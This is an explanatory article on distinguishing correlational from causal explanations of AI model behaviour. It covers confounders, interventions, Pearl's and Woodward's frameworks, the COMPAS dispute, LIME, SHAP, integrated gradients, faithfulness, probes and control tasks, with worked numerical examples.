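# Correlational and causal explanations of AI model behaviour

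## What makes an explanation causal rather than correlational?

An explanation of an AI model's behaviour describes why the model produced one output and not another. It usually names an attribute, which is a describable property of an input or output, such as length, tone or the presence of a name. A correlational explanation is based on the attribute and the behaviour occurring together. A causal explanation makes the stronger claim that changing the attribute, with other things held fixed, would change the behaviour. In ordinary speech, "the model refused because the request was toxic" can mean either.

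*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses refusals to show why the difference matters. One language model (a system that generates text) might refuse a request because of something like a concept of toxicity, while another might refuse it because of surface features that often accompany toxic requests, such as the mention of particular demographic groups. Both could refuse the same test prompts, but the first is much more likely to behave safely on new ones.

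### An invented example: tone and typos

A reward model scores responses, and developers use the scores to train other models or to select among their outputs. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points to any reply without typos and 0 to any other. An auditor who does not know this collects a large set of replies and labels each one friendly or curt. Of the friendly replies, 90% are typo-free, compared with 30% of the curt ones, so the friendly replies average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points and the curt ones 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The auditor wrongly reports that the model rewards friendliness. Changing a reply's tone without adding or removing typos would not change its score.

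Write W = 1 for a friendly reply, W = 0 for a curt one, R for the reward and E for an average. The auditor has computed the naive difference:

E[R | W = 1] − E[R | W = 0] = 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2

As a description of these replies the number is correct, and a bigger sample would only make it more precise. The mistake is to read it as a measure of what tone does. Typos are a confounder here, a factor linked to both the attribute and the behaviour, which can make an inert attribute look influential. (Stricter usage reserves the word for a common cause. Perhaps hurried writers are both curt and careless; then hurry is the common cause, and typos are the route by which it reaches the score.)

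What the auditor needs is an intervention: deliberately setting one factor and observing what the model then does. For each reply, let Y(1) be its friendly version and Y(0) its curt version, identical in every other respect. The average treatment effect is the mean change in output when the attribute is switched on and everything else stays the same:

E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))]

Both versions of a reply contain the same typos, so the difference within every pair is zero, and so is the average. The same calculation for correct spelling gives 2 points, which happens to equal the naive difference. A correlational figure can therefore be correct, but the figure alone doesn't show whether it is.

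*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses this quantity to study real reward models and warns of nearly the same problem. If the negative replies in a test set also tend to have more typos and sloppier formatting, comparing averages mixes the effects of all three. A dataset normally contains only one of the two versions of each reply, so *RATE* uses a language model to write the missing one.

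The auditor could also get the right answer without editing any replies, by comparing friendly and curt replies that match on typos. Among typo-free replies, both tones score 2, and among the rest, both score 0. The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes the general method in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), which is to compute the relationship separately at each value of the confounder, then average the results, weighted by how common each value is. If half the replies are friendly, 60% of the whole set is typo-free, and the method gives 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points for both tones. But it works only if the auditor has recorded typos and there is no other confounder. In Pearl's three-variable example, the data can neither confirm nor refute the assumption that there is no other confounder.

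The same problem arises when researchers call a feature "important". *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines several notions of importance, each by the condition under which a feature has none. In the invented example, tone is important in the marginal statistical sense because knowing it helps predict the score. It is unimportant in the conditional sense because it adds no predictive information once the typos are known. It is also unimportant in the functional sense, because the scoring rule never depends on it, and in the causal sense, because setting it does not change the score. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers should not swap one importance method for another, or benchmark them against each other, without knowing that they target the same notion.

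### Woodward's account of explanation

The philosopher James Woodward built a general theory of explanation on interventions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* summarises it, C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of its values. Explaining E then means showing how E would have differed had C been different (Woodward 1997). For example, birth control pills don't explain why a man who takes them does not become pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. Causal relationships can also hold over a limited range. Hooke's law correctly gives the force of a spring unless the spring is stretched too far, and an explanation of a model's behaviour may likewise hold for the prompts a researcher tried but fail for others.

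The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* requires an intervention to be "surgical", meaning that it can affect the outcome only through the factor under study. In its example, a drug has no effect of its own but triggers a placebo effect, so patients who take it recover more often. Giving the drug is a manipulation but not an intervention in this sense, because it affects recovery only through the placebo effect. Similarly, if an editor makes curt replies friendlier and also corrects their spelling, the scores can rise because of the spelling even if tone has no effect.

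### Pearl's three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. Association concerns how seeing X should change one's belief about Y, written P(y | x). For example, a shop's records may show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Intervention concerns what would happen to Y if one set X to some value, written P(y | do(x)). The effect of doubling a price is one example. Sales records alone do not settle it, because earlier price rises may have happened in different circumstances. Counterfactuals concern the causes of something that has already happened, such as whether aspirin stopped a particular headache. Anyone who can answer questions at a higher level can answer those at lower levels, but being able to answer lower-level questions is not enough to answer higher-level ones.

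Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the levels to refusal in language models. At the level of association, researchers label prompts by whether the model refused, and find that the activations at some internal layer (the numbers the network computes there while processing an input) predict refusal. This supports the claim that refusal can be read off that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both these activations and the refusal.

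At the level of intervention, the researchers overwrite that layer's activations with chosen values, leave the rest of the computation intact, and find that the refusal rate changes. This shows that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the only refusal mechanism, since other components might do the same job, or that the result will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals).

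The counterfactual question concerns a single case. For example, after a jailbreak gets a model to give a harmful answer, researchers might ask what change in the activations would have made it refuse the same prompt. A good answer explains that one run, and researchers need further evidence to extend it to other prompts.

### Why a model can be rerun

In most sciences, researchers cannot test claims at the counterfactual level directly. As Pearl points out, researchers cannot take people who received a drug and rerun the experiment on them without it. Instead, they compare groups and learn about average effects.

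A trained model is unusual in that a researcher can run it, change one thing, and run it again. Its parameters stay fixed between runs, and the same input and random draws give, at least in principle, the same output. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) treats simple layered networks as what Pearl calls structural causal models, in this case with no randomness. The inputs are variables set from outside, the activations are variables that the network determines, and the weights fix the equations linking them. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, likewise describes neural networks as complete causal graphs, which fully account for how any valid input becomes an output. The idea extends to agents in simulated worlds. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), an analyst resets the simulator to a chosen state, changes one factor, and lets events run again.

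Joshi and colleagues are more cautious, holding that most "counterfactual" claims about the insides of language models are really interventional claims, because a true counterfactual requires a structural model specifying what stays fixed. The disagreement looks smaller once we consider what the researcher is changing. If it is the value of a single neuron in a fully recorded run, everything else about the run is known, so the researcher can find out what would have happened by rerunning it with the new value. Honesty or tone has no single number to reset, so the researcher must decide which numbers or words stand for it, and which should remain as they were, before rerunning the model.

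### Causes in the model and causes in the world

An input can cause a model's output without causing the thing that the output describes. For example, when a program predicts a disease from symptoms, the fever entry causes the prediction, even though the disease causes the fever in the patient. Deleting the entry may change the prediction, but it does not change the patient's illness. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, avoid confusing the two causal relationships by treating a person's true features and the values entered into the algorithm as separate variables. The only causal knowledge an analyst then needs to find out what the algorithm does with its inputs is that the inputs cause the output, regardless of how the features affect each other in the world.

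For other purposes, causal dependencies between inputs matter a great deal. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) describes a bank whose network scores loan applicants for risk. High expenses without a high income can cause negative cashflow, so an explanation that changes the cashflow entry directly may hide the role of the expenses. In a case study of a US food assistance programme, Strobel and colleagues found that ignoring such dependencies more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and that 14.9% of those causes were spurious. The reliability of that percentage depends on the causal model of the applicants that they supplied.

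The two approaches suit different people. An auditor checking whether a lender's model uses a forbidden entry should change only that entry, as Janzing and colleagues recommend. A rejected applicant wants to know what would have had to be different in their life, where expenses and cashflow do not change independently.

### Four things people call a "reason"

Someone who asks why a model produced an output may want to know what caused that particular output. In the invented example, a curt reply scored 0 because it contained a typo. Real cases often have more than one cause. Strobel and colleagues searched for minimal causes, which are sets of factors in which every factor is needed, and found more than one for the same prediction in 68.7% of their instances.

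A developer choosing between reward models will care more about what drives outputs on average, so the average treatment effect is the natural measure. However, opposite effects can cancel out in the average. An attribute that adds a point to half of all responses and takes a point from the other half has an average effect of zero, even though it changes every response's score. Reber and colleagues also estimate the effect separately for responses that have an attribute and those that lack it, and report that the two can differ substantially.

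"Reason" can also refer to whatever in training produced the tendency. For example, the people whose ratings shaped the reward model may have marked down sloppy text. The corresponding intervention is to change the training data and retrain the model, which takes far more compute than rerunning a finished one. Mueller and colleagues mention influence functions, which trace a model's behaviour to specific training examples. Even a correct account of the training does not explain what triggered the behaviour in a given reply.

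Finally, people ask for reasons when they want a justification, an argument that the output is right. A model may answer a sum correctly and attach a valid derivation, even though it reached the answer another way. The derivation justifies the answer without explaining how the model got it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu that distinguishes an accurate description of the model's decision process from a sound argument for solving the task.

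### Faithful and plausible explanations

Justifications are easy to mistake for explanations because they are persuasive. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its output. "The model rewards friendliness" is a plausible but false account of the invented reward model. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case.

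Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot test faithfulness by rating explanations, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that explanations improve people's work does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

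Newer tools describe a model's internal states in ordinary sentences, which can be very convincing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the example of a description in which the model decides to soften bad news, which is highly plausible but may be unfaithful. The paper argues that any check should be able to refute the explanation, for instance by comparing its predictions with what the model does under intervention.

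Such checks are still indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they assess faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions. Every number in the model can be inspected, but a complete list of them is not an explanation that anyone could use, and anything shorter leaves something out. For that reason, Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task and range of inputs.

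## What do surrogate models and importance scores reveal about the original model?

A surrogate model is a simpler model that researchers fit to another model's outputs and use to explain that model. A feature attribution is a score for how much one input feature contributed to an output. How much either reveals about the original model depends largely on whether the analyst could rerun that model on changed inputs or only had records of past outputs.

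### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Courts across the United States use it, and its maker, Northpointe, keeps the calculation secret. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a logistic regression, a simple model with one coefficient per factor, to the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The factors included race, age, gender and criminal history, and race received a large coefficient. ProPublica wrote that this test had "isolated the effect of race" from the other factors. It reported that black defendants were 45% more likely to be rated at higher risk of committing any future crime, and 77% more likely to be rated at higher risk of committing a violent one. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

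In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) repeated the regression on slightly different data and also found a large race coefficient. They then subtracted their estimate of age's contribution from the scores and fitted pairs of models, one with race as an input and one without, to the remainder. With boosted decision trees, the typical error on the general score was 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it. In all eight pairs, adding race reduced the error by only about 1.5 to 3%.

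A variable can have a large coefficient even if adding it improves accuracy only slightly. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger than white ones, and the researchers estimated that the general score fell by 0.056 points per year of age up to 33, but by only 0.021 per year after 50. According to Rudin and colleagues, ProPublica's regression modelled the effect of age only as a straight line. The race coefficient could therefore reflect some of the age effect that the straight line missed.

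Rudin and colleagues conclude that an accurate model that uses race does not prove that COMPAS uses race. By the same logic, COMPAS could still use race even if a model without it is accurate. They could not see COMPAS itself, so they could not change one input and recompute a score. Northpointe's documented formula for the violence score combines age and age at first arrest with scales for violence, noncompliance, and work and education, and has no race term. But Rudin and colleagues' analysis suggests that the documentation is wrong about age. They also had none of the 12 questionnaire items behind the work and education scale, and they expected those items to be highly correlated with race. Their result shows that one cannot infer what COMPAS uses from ProPublica's coefficient, but it remains open whether COMPAS depends on race or on stand-ins for it.

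### How LIME fits a local surrogate

An analyst who can query the model doesn't have to rely on past records. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a surrogate around a single input. For a text classifier, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Write the text as a list of its words, each marked present (1) or absent (0).
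2. Make many altered copies, perhaps 5,000, by deleting random selections of words.
3. Run the original model f on each copy z and record the probability it gives to the class of interest.
4. Give each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Choose up to K words and fit a linear model g to them, making the weighted error Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible.

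The coefficients of g are the explanation. A word with a large positive coefficient tended to raise the probability when it was present.

Steps 2 and 3 intervene on the input, so they can reveal that a classifier depends on an irrelevant cue. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. That correlation explains why the classifier learned the word, but the deletions provide the evidence that it uses the word.

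The surrogate can still be a poor description. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME explains images by greying out patches, and no combination of present and absent patches can represent a colour tone. If the model's output is strongly curved even close to the input, no linear surrogate will match it, although the analyst can measure the mismatch on the altered copies. The random deletions are another source of error. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to sampling noise because of the weights, whereas *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

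### How SHAP averages over subsets

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods produce explanations of the same form, a base value plus one score per feature. They proposed SHAP, which calculates the scores as Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's payoff among its members. Let F be the set of all features, and let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in a subset S are known. The score of feature i is:

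φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second bracket is the change in expected output when i is added to S. The score is therefore the average change in expected output from adding i when the features are added in random order.

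Suppose a lender's model gives 10 points to applicants who have both a steady income and collateral, and 0 to everyone else. For simplicity, we treat an unknown feature as absent. For an applicant with both, adding income first changes the total by 0 points, and adding it after collateral changes the total by 10. Income's importance score is the average of these two changes, 5, and collateral gets the same score. But neither change is 5 points, and removing either feature would lower this applicant's total by all 10.

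Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive form with three properties. The scores and the base value add up to the model's output. A feature missing from the input scores zero. A feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Because 20 features have more than a million subsets, they estimate the scores with a weighted regression like LIME's, using weights derived from the Shapley formula.

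However, the proof takes v as given. A model normally needs a value for every feature, so the analyst must choose what to substitute for the unknown ones, and this choice can change the answer.

### A non-zero score for an unused feature

Janzing and colleagues show this with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores its second feature. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always identical in the data. The conditional version of SHAP averages the model's output over cases that match the known features. The marginal version fixes the known features and draws the others from their usual distribution, whether or not the resulting combination occurs in the data.

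| Known features | v, conditional | v, marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ only | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ only | x₂, which equals x₁ | 1/2 |
| Both | x₁ | x₁ |

With two features, the Shapley formula gives equal weight to the change x₂ makes when it arrives first and the change it makes when it arrives second:

Conditional: φ₂ = ½(x₁ − ½) + ½(x₁ − x₁) = x₁/2 − 1/4

Marginal: φ₂ = ½(½ − ½) + ½(x₁ − x₁) = 0

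The unused feature, x₂, has a conditional score of +1/4 when both features equal 1 and −1/4 when both equal 0. Learning x₂ helps predict the output because it reveals x₁, and conditional SHAP counts that information as a contribution.

The same thing happens to tone in the invented reward model. A friendly reply without typos scores 2, which is 0.8 above the average of 1.2. If the spelling is unknown, learning that the reply is friendly raises the expected score from 1.2 to 1.8. If the spelling is known, it adds nothing. Conditional SHAP averages these two increases, 0.6 and 0, so it gives tone a score of 0.3 and spelling the remaining 0.5. Marginal SHAP gives the whole 0.8 to spelling.

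Janzing and colleagues prove that the marginal v(S) equals the expected output when someone sets the inputs in S to the given values, written E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] in Pearl's notation. Marginal SHAP is therefore built from interventions on inputs, so not every importance score is correlational. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but found it hard to compute, so they approximated it with the marginal version by assuming that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the right quantity, and that researchers who try to bring the approximation closer to the conditional version make it worse.

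Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. He shows that when two features are correlated, the conditional scores are the average of the scores from two causal accounts, one in which the first feature changes the second and one in which the second changes the first. Neither account is true of a program's inputs, because an analyst can set each input separately.

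Conditional scores still have a use. If a lender's model uses postcodes but not race, marginal SHAP gives race a score of zero, while conditional SHAP can reveal that race predicts the output. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) discuss this argument in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* and mention redlining, the classic case of discrimination by neighbourhood. But they also find that conditional scores depend on which features the analyst lists. Adding an exact copy of one feature changes the scores of the others, even if the model's outputs on real cases stay the same. Two auditors who list different features could therefore report different scores for the same model.

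### Unrealistic inputs

The usual objection to the marginal version is that it relies on inputs that could never occur. In the example above, the analyst must run the model with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, although the two are always equal in the data. Rozenfeld describes a dataset that records age and whether a person has a driving licence, where the marginal calculation can produce a licensed driver under 16. Kumar and colleagues point out that a model has learned little about such inputs, so its outputs for them may have nothing to do with the real case the analyst wants to explain. LIME has a similar problem when it deletes words and leaves broken sentences.

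A second model, g(x₁, x₂) = x₂, gives the same output as f in every real case, but marginal SHAP credits x₂ in g and x₁ in f. This difference doesn't matter to someone who cares only about cases like those in the data, but it matters a lot to someone who fears that the two features will stop matching later, because f and g will then give different outputs.

Rozenfeld considers the marginal version's unrealistic inputs a practical problem that analysts can often reduce, but thinks the conditional version is unsound in principle. Kumar and colleagues see serious problems with both. The case for the marginal version is stronger when the question is only what a program does with its inputs, as long as the analyst checks how many of the queries resemble real data. Developers can also manipulate these scores to make a model look fairer than it is.

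### The impossibility theorem

Some users want to know whether changing one feature would change the output, such as whether a higher credit score would improve an applicant's chance of a loan. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of importance scores cannot in general be used to answer such questions.

The theorem covers methods that satisfy two axioms, completeness and linearity. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline. Linearity, in the paper's sense, requires that when a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients, another widely used method, satisfy both axioms.

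To use integrated gradients, an analyst chooses a baseline input x′, such as an all-black image, and moves in a straight line from it to the real input x. At each point the analyst calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as feature i changes. The score is the average gradient along the line, multiplied by how far the feature moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

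A model with a single feature, f(x) = x² − 3x, outputs 0 at both the baseline x = 0 and the real input x = 3, so by completeness the feature's score must be 0. Yet at x = 3 the output is rising at a rate of 3 per unit of x. A user would therefore be wrong to take the zero to mean "this feature makes no difference here", because the score measures the net change in output from the baseline to the input, not the effect of small changes near the input.

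Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. They also assume that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near x and any number, there is a model that behaves that way near x and has that number as its score. One can construct it by adjusting what the model does further away. A model that rises near x and a model that falls near x can therefore have the same score.

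Here, "no better than random guessing" means that a user's sensitivity and specificity in judging whether a model is sensitive to a feature add up to at most 1. The user's sensitivity is the probability of answering yes when the model is sensitive to the feature, and their specificity is the probability of answering no when it is not. For someone who guesses, the two always add up to exactly 1. For example, a user who ignores the score and answers yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. By the theorem, the sum is at most 1 for any rule based only on the scores.

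But both probabilities are for the worst model in the class, so the theorem does not show that the scores usually mislead people about the models they train. For example, all the methods recover the behaviour of a linear model exactly. To test the scores in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied individual features by up to 10% of their range, recorded how the outputs changed, and compared these changes with the scores. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was comparable to guessing.

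The paper proposes stating the question exactly and then querying the model repeatedly. To find out whether a feature matters within some range, the user draws random values from that range, runs the model on each, and checks whether the output changes by more than a chosen amount. The paper gives an example with ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray. If the output cannot change faster than the input, roughly 20,000 runs are enough to detect a 1% change in output over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For a single feature and the same thresholds, the paper's formula gives a detection rate of 92% after five runs.

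### Testing the scores against interventions

Importance methods often disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. They trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline or the treatment of absent features. Agreement between several methods does not necessarily mean that their scores are trustworthy. Two studies from 2026 compared scores directly with the effects of interventions.

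In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested importance scores for the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the inputs of seven language models. The scores came either from gradients or from attention, the weights with which a model combines information from different tokens. The researchers kept the top-scoring 20% of tokens, removed the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They then repeated this with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens.

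In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for being positive, and an empty text scores 0.50. The explanation picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive", and the score is 0.72 with only those two words left. The explanation preserves (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal. If it preserves more of the signal than 46 of 50 random sets of words, its win rate is 92%. This comparison matters because deleting most of a text nearly always damages the prediction, whichever words remain.

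On English texts, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and scoring method. Most of the 18 used gradients, which often gave high scores to function words at the start of a sentence. Basu and Chakraborty call these explanations worse than random. That is a strong description for the half with win rates within five points of 50%, but the lowest win rate was 29.5%.

The result also depended on the type of intervention. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced the unselected tokens with tokens from other texts instead of deleting them, 5 of 28 attention results crossed the 55% threshold for positive evidence. For one Llama model on a test of logical inference, the win rate dropped from 86.4% to 42.6%. For a Qwen model on the same test, it was about 77% with both interventions. They recommend reporting both figures and treating a gap between them as a measure of uncertainty.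 They also found no detectable correlation between win rates and how well the selected words matched those that people had marked as relevant.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied features inside GPT-2, a small language model. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features that researchers can label. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained probes, small classifiers that use these features to predict whether a film review was positive, and scored each feature's importance to the probes with SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method. They then changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured how much its preference between the words "wonderful" and "awful" shifted.

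For the more complex of two probes, the rank correlations between the three methods' scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. The scores' correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and the lowest was not statistically significant. None of the methods predicted whether a feature would push GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or towards "awful". With the simpler, linear probe, all three methods give identical scores for mathematical reasons, so their perfect agreement is uninformative.

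The mismatch may have arisen because the scores explained the probe, whereas the interventions acted on GPT-2. The probe may rely on features that GPT-2 does not use in the same way, so SHAP could be right about the probe and still be a poor guide to GPT-2. SHAP could also be wrong about the probe, and the experiment does not separate the two possibilities. It also covers only one model, one layer and one task. But people who read such scores usually want to know about the language model, and for that purpose the agreement between methods was misleading.

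Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested SHAP on sentences they had edited in known ways. When they added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP distinguished the features that had changed from random others with an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.52. They suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a feature does not contribute.

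### Models that need no surrogate

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for decisions such as bail and parole, people should use models they can read directly instead of fitting explanations to opaque ones. A surrogate that agrees with the original model in 90% of cases misrepresents it in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. Even a surrogate that agrees almost perfectly may use different features, as ProPublica's surrogate may have done. She proposes calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends", which are fair names for anything an analyst fits to recorded outputs alone.

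Rudin argues that readable models are often no less accurate than other models when the data has meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. A model with three if-then rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. Anyone can read the rules and see that race is not an input. A reader could still ask whether past crimes act as a stand-in for race, but wouldn't have to reconstruct the model first.

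Language is a harder case because nobody can write a short list of rules that produces fluent text. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how the company Guide Labs tried to build interpretability into the training of Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The team labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with a library of over 33,000 concepts, then placed a concept module between the main network and the layer that chooses words. The score for each possible word is exactly the sum of the module's contributions, so nobody needs a surrogate to estimate those contributions. An operator can also strengthen or suppress a concept and see how the text changes.

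The training also addresses the problem of unrealistic inputs. The developers trained Steerling-8B to fill in words hidden at random, so hiding a word to test its influence gives the model the kind of input it was trained on.

The concept module accounts for 4% of the parameters. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In their smaller experiments, the performance lost by adding the module did not grow with scale. This is good evidence that interpretability need not ruin a language model's performance, at least at this size. However, the exact sum covers only the last step, from concepts to words. The main network, which determines which concepts are active, is still a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, and part of each prediction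 passes through a channel without human-readable labels.

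## Does finding a concept inside a model show that the model uses it?

Steerling-8B has labelled concepts because its developers built them in. With most models, researchers have to look for concepts in the activations after training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this. Researchers can start from a concept, such as tone or grammatical gender, and look for a part of the network that corresponds to it, or they can start from a part of the network and look for a concept that describes it. Both methods usually rely on the concept and the activations occurring together, and this correlation does not show that the model's output depends on the concept.

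### Probes, concept directions and labels

To train a probe for a concept, a researcher runs the model on inputs with known labels and records the activations **a** at some layer. A linear probe computes **w** · **a** + b, with **w** and b chosen so that the result is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new inputs.

A probe can be accurate without showing that the model represents the concept. Suppose that half the replies to the invented reward model are friendly, and that its activations record only whether a reply contains typos. A probe that labels every typo-free reply "friendly" correctly classifies 90% of the friendly replies and 70% of the curt ones, so its accuracy is 80%. The auditor might conclude that the model represents tone, although the activations contain no information about tone beyond its correlation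 with typos.

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) uses a probe's weights as a direction in the model's activation space. To find out whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher trains a linear probe to separate the activations of striped pictures from those of random pictures. The researcher then calculates, for each zebra picture, whether moving the activations slightly in the probe's direction would raise the classifier's score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which it would. Because this score depends on the effect of changing the activations, it is closer to an intervention than a probe's accuracy is. But the direction still depends on what appears together in the training pictures. If most of the striped pictures also show grass, the direction may partly represent grass. *Line of Sight* (2025) applies a simpler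 method to models that handle both images and text. It averages the activations for each of two classes of image and subtracts one average from the other. The same problem affects this method.

Researchers who start from a part of the network often begin with a neuron, a single number in a layer's activations. But as Sharkey and colleagues note, single neurons seem to respond to several kinds of things. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the activations as a sum:

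a ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, and only a few of the strengths fᵢ are above zero for any one input. As Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the training objective favours an accurate reconstruction with few active features. The objective does not depend on what the model then outputs.

To label a neuron or feature, a researcher collects the texts that activate it most, asks a language model what they have in common, and scores the label by how well it predicts activity on other texts. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini labelled 100 randomly chosen neurons and used each label to sort 20 new texts, 10 that activated the neuron and 10 that did not. It sorted 87% of the texts correctly for a network designed to be interpretable and 57% for a small conventional one, compared with 50% expected from guessing. This score does not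 measure the neuron's effect on the model's output.

### Control tasks

A probe with enough capacity and training data can learn almost any labelling, including one unrelated to how the model organises information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a control task. The real task was to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. A probe can succeed at the control task only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

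A linear probe on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe is slightly more accurate but much worse evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units reduced its accuracy on the control to 80.6% and left its accuracy on the real task almost unchanged.

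Random labels do not expose every confounder. In the invented example, a probe that reads spelling does well on the real tone labels and badly on random ones, so it looks selective. To rule out spelling, the auditor would need to shuffle the tone labels only among replies with the same spelling. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by reading position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so the real probes used information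 besides position.

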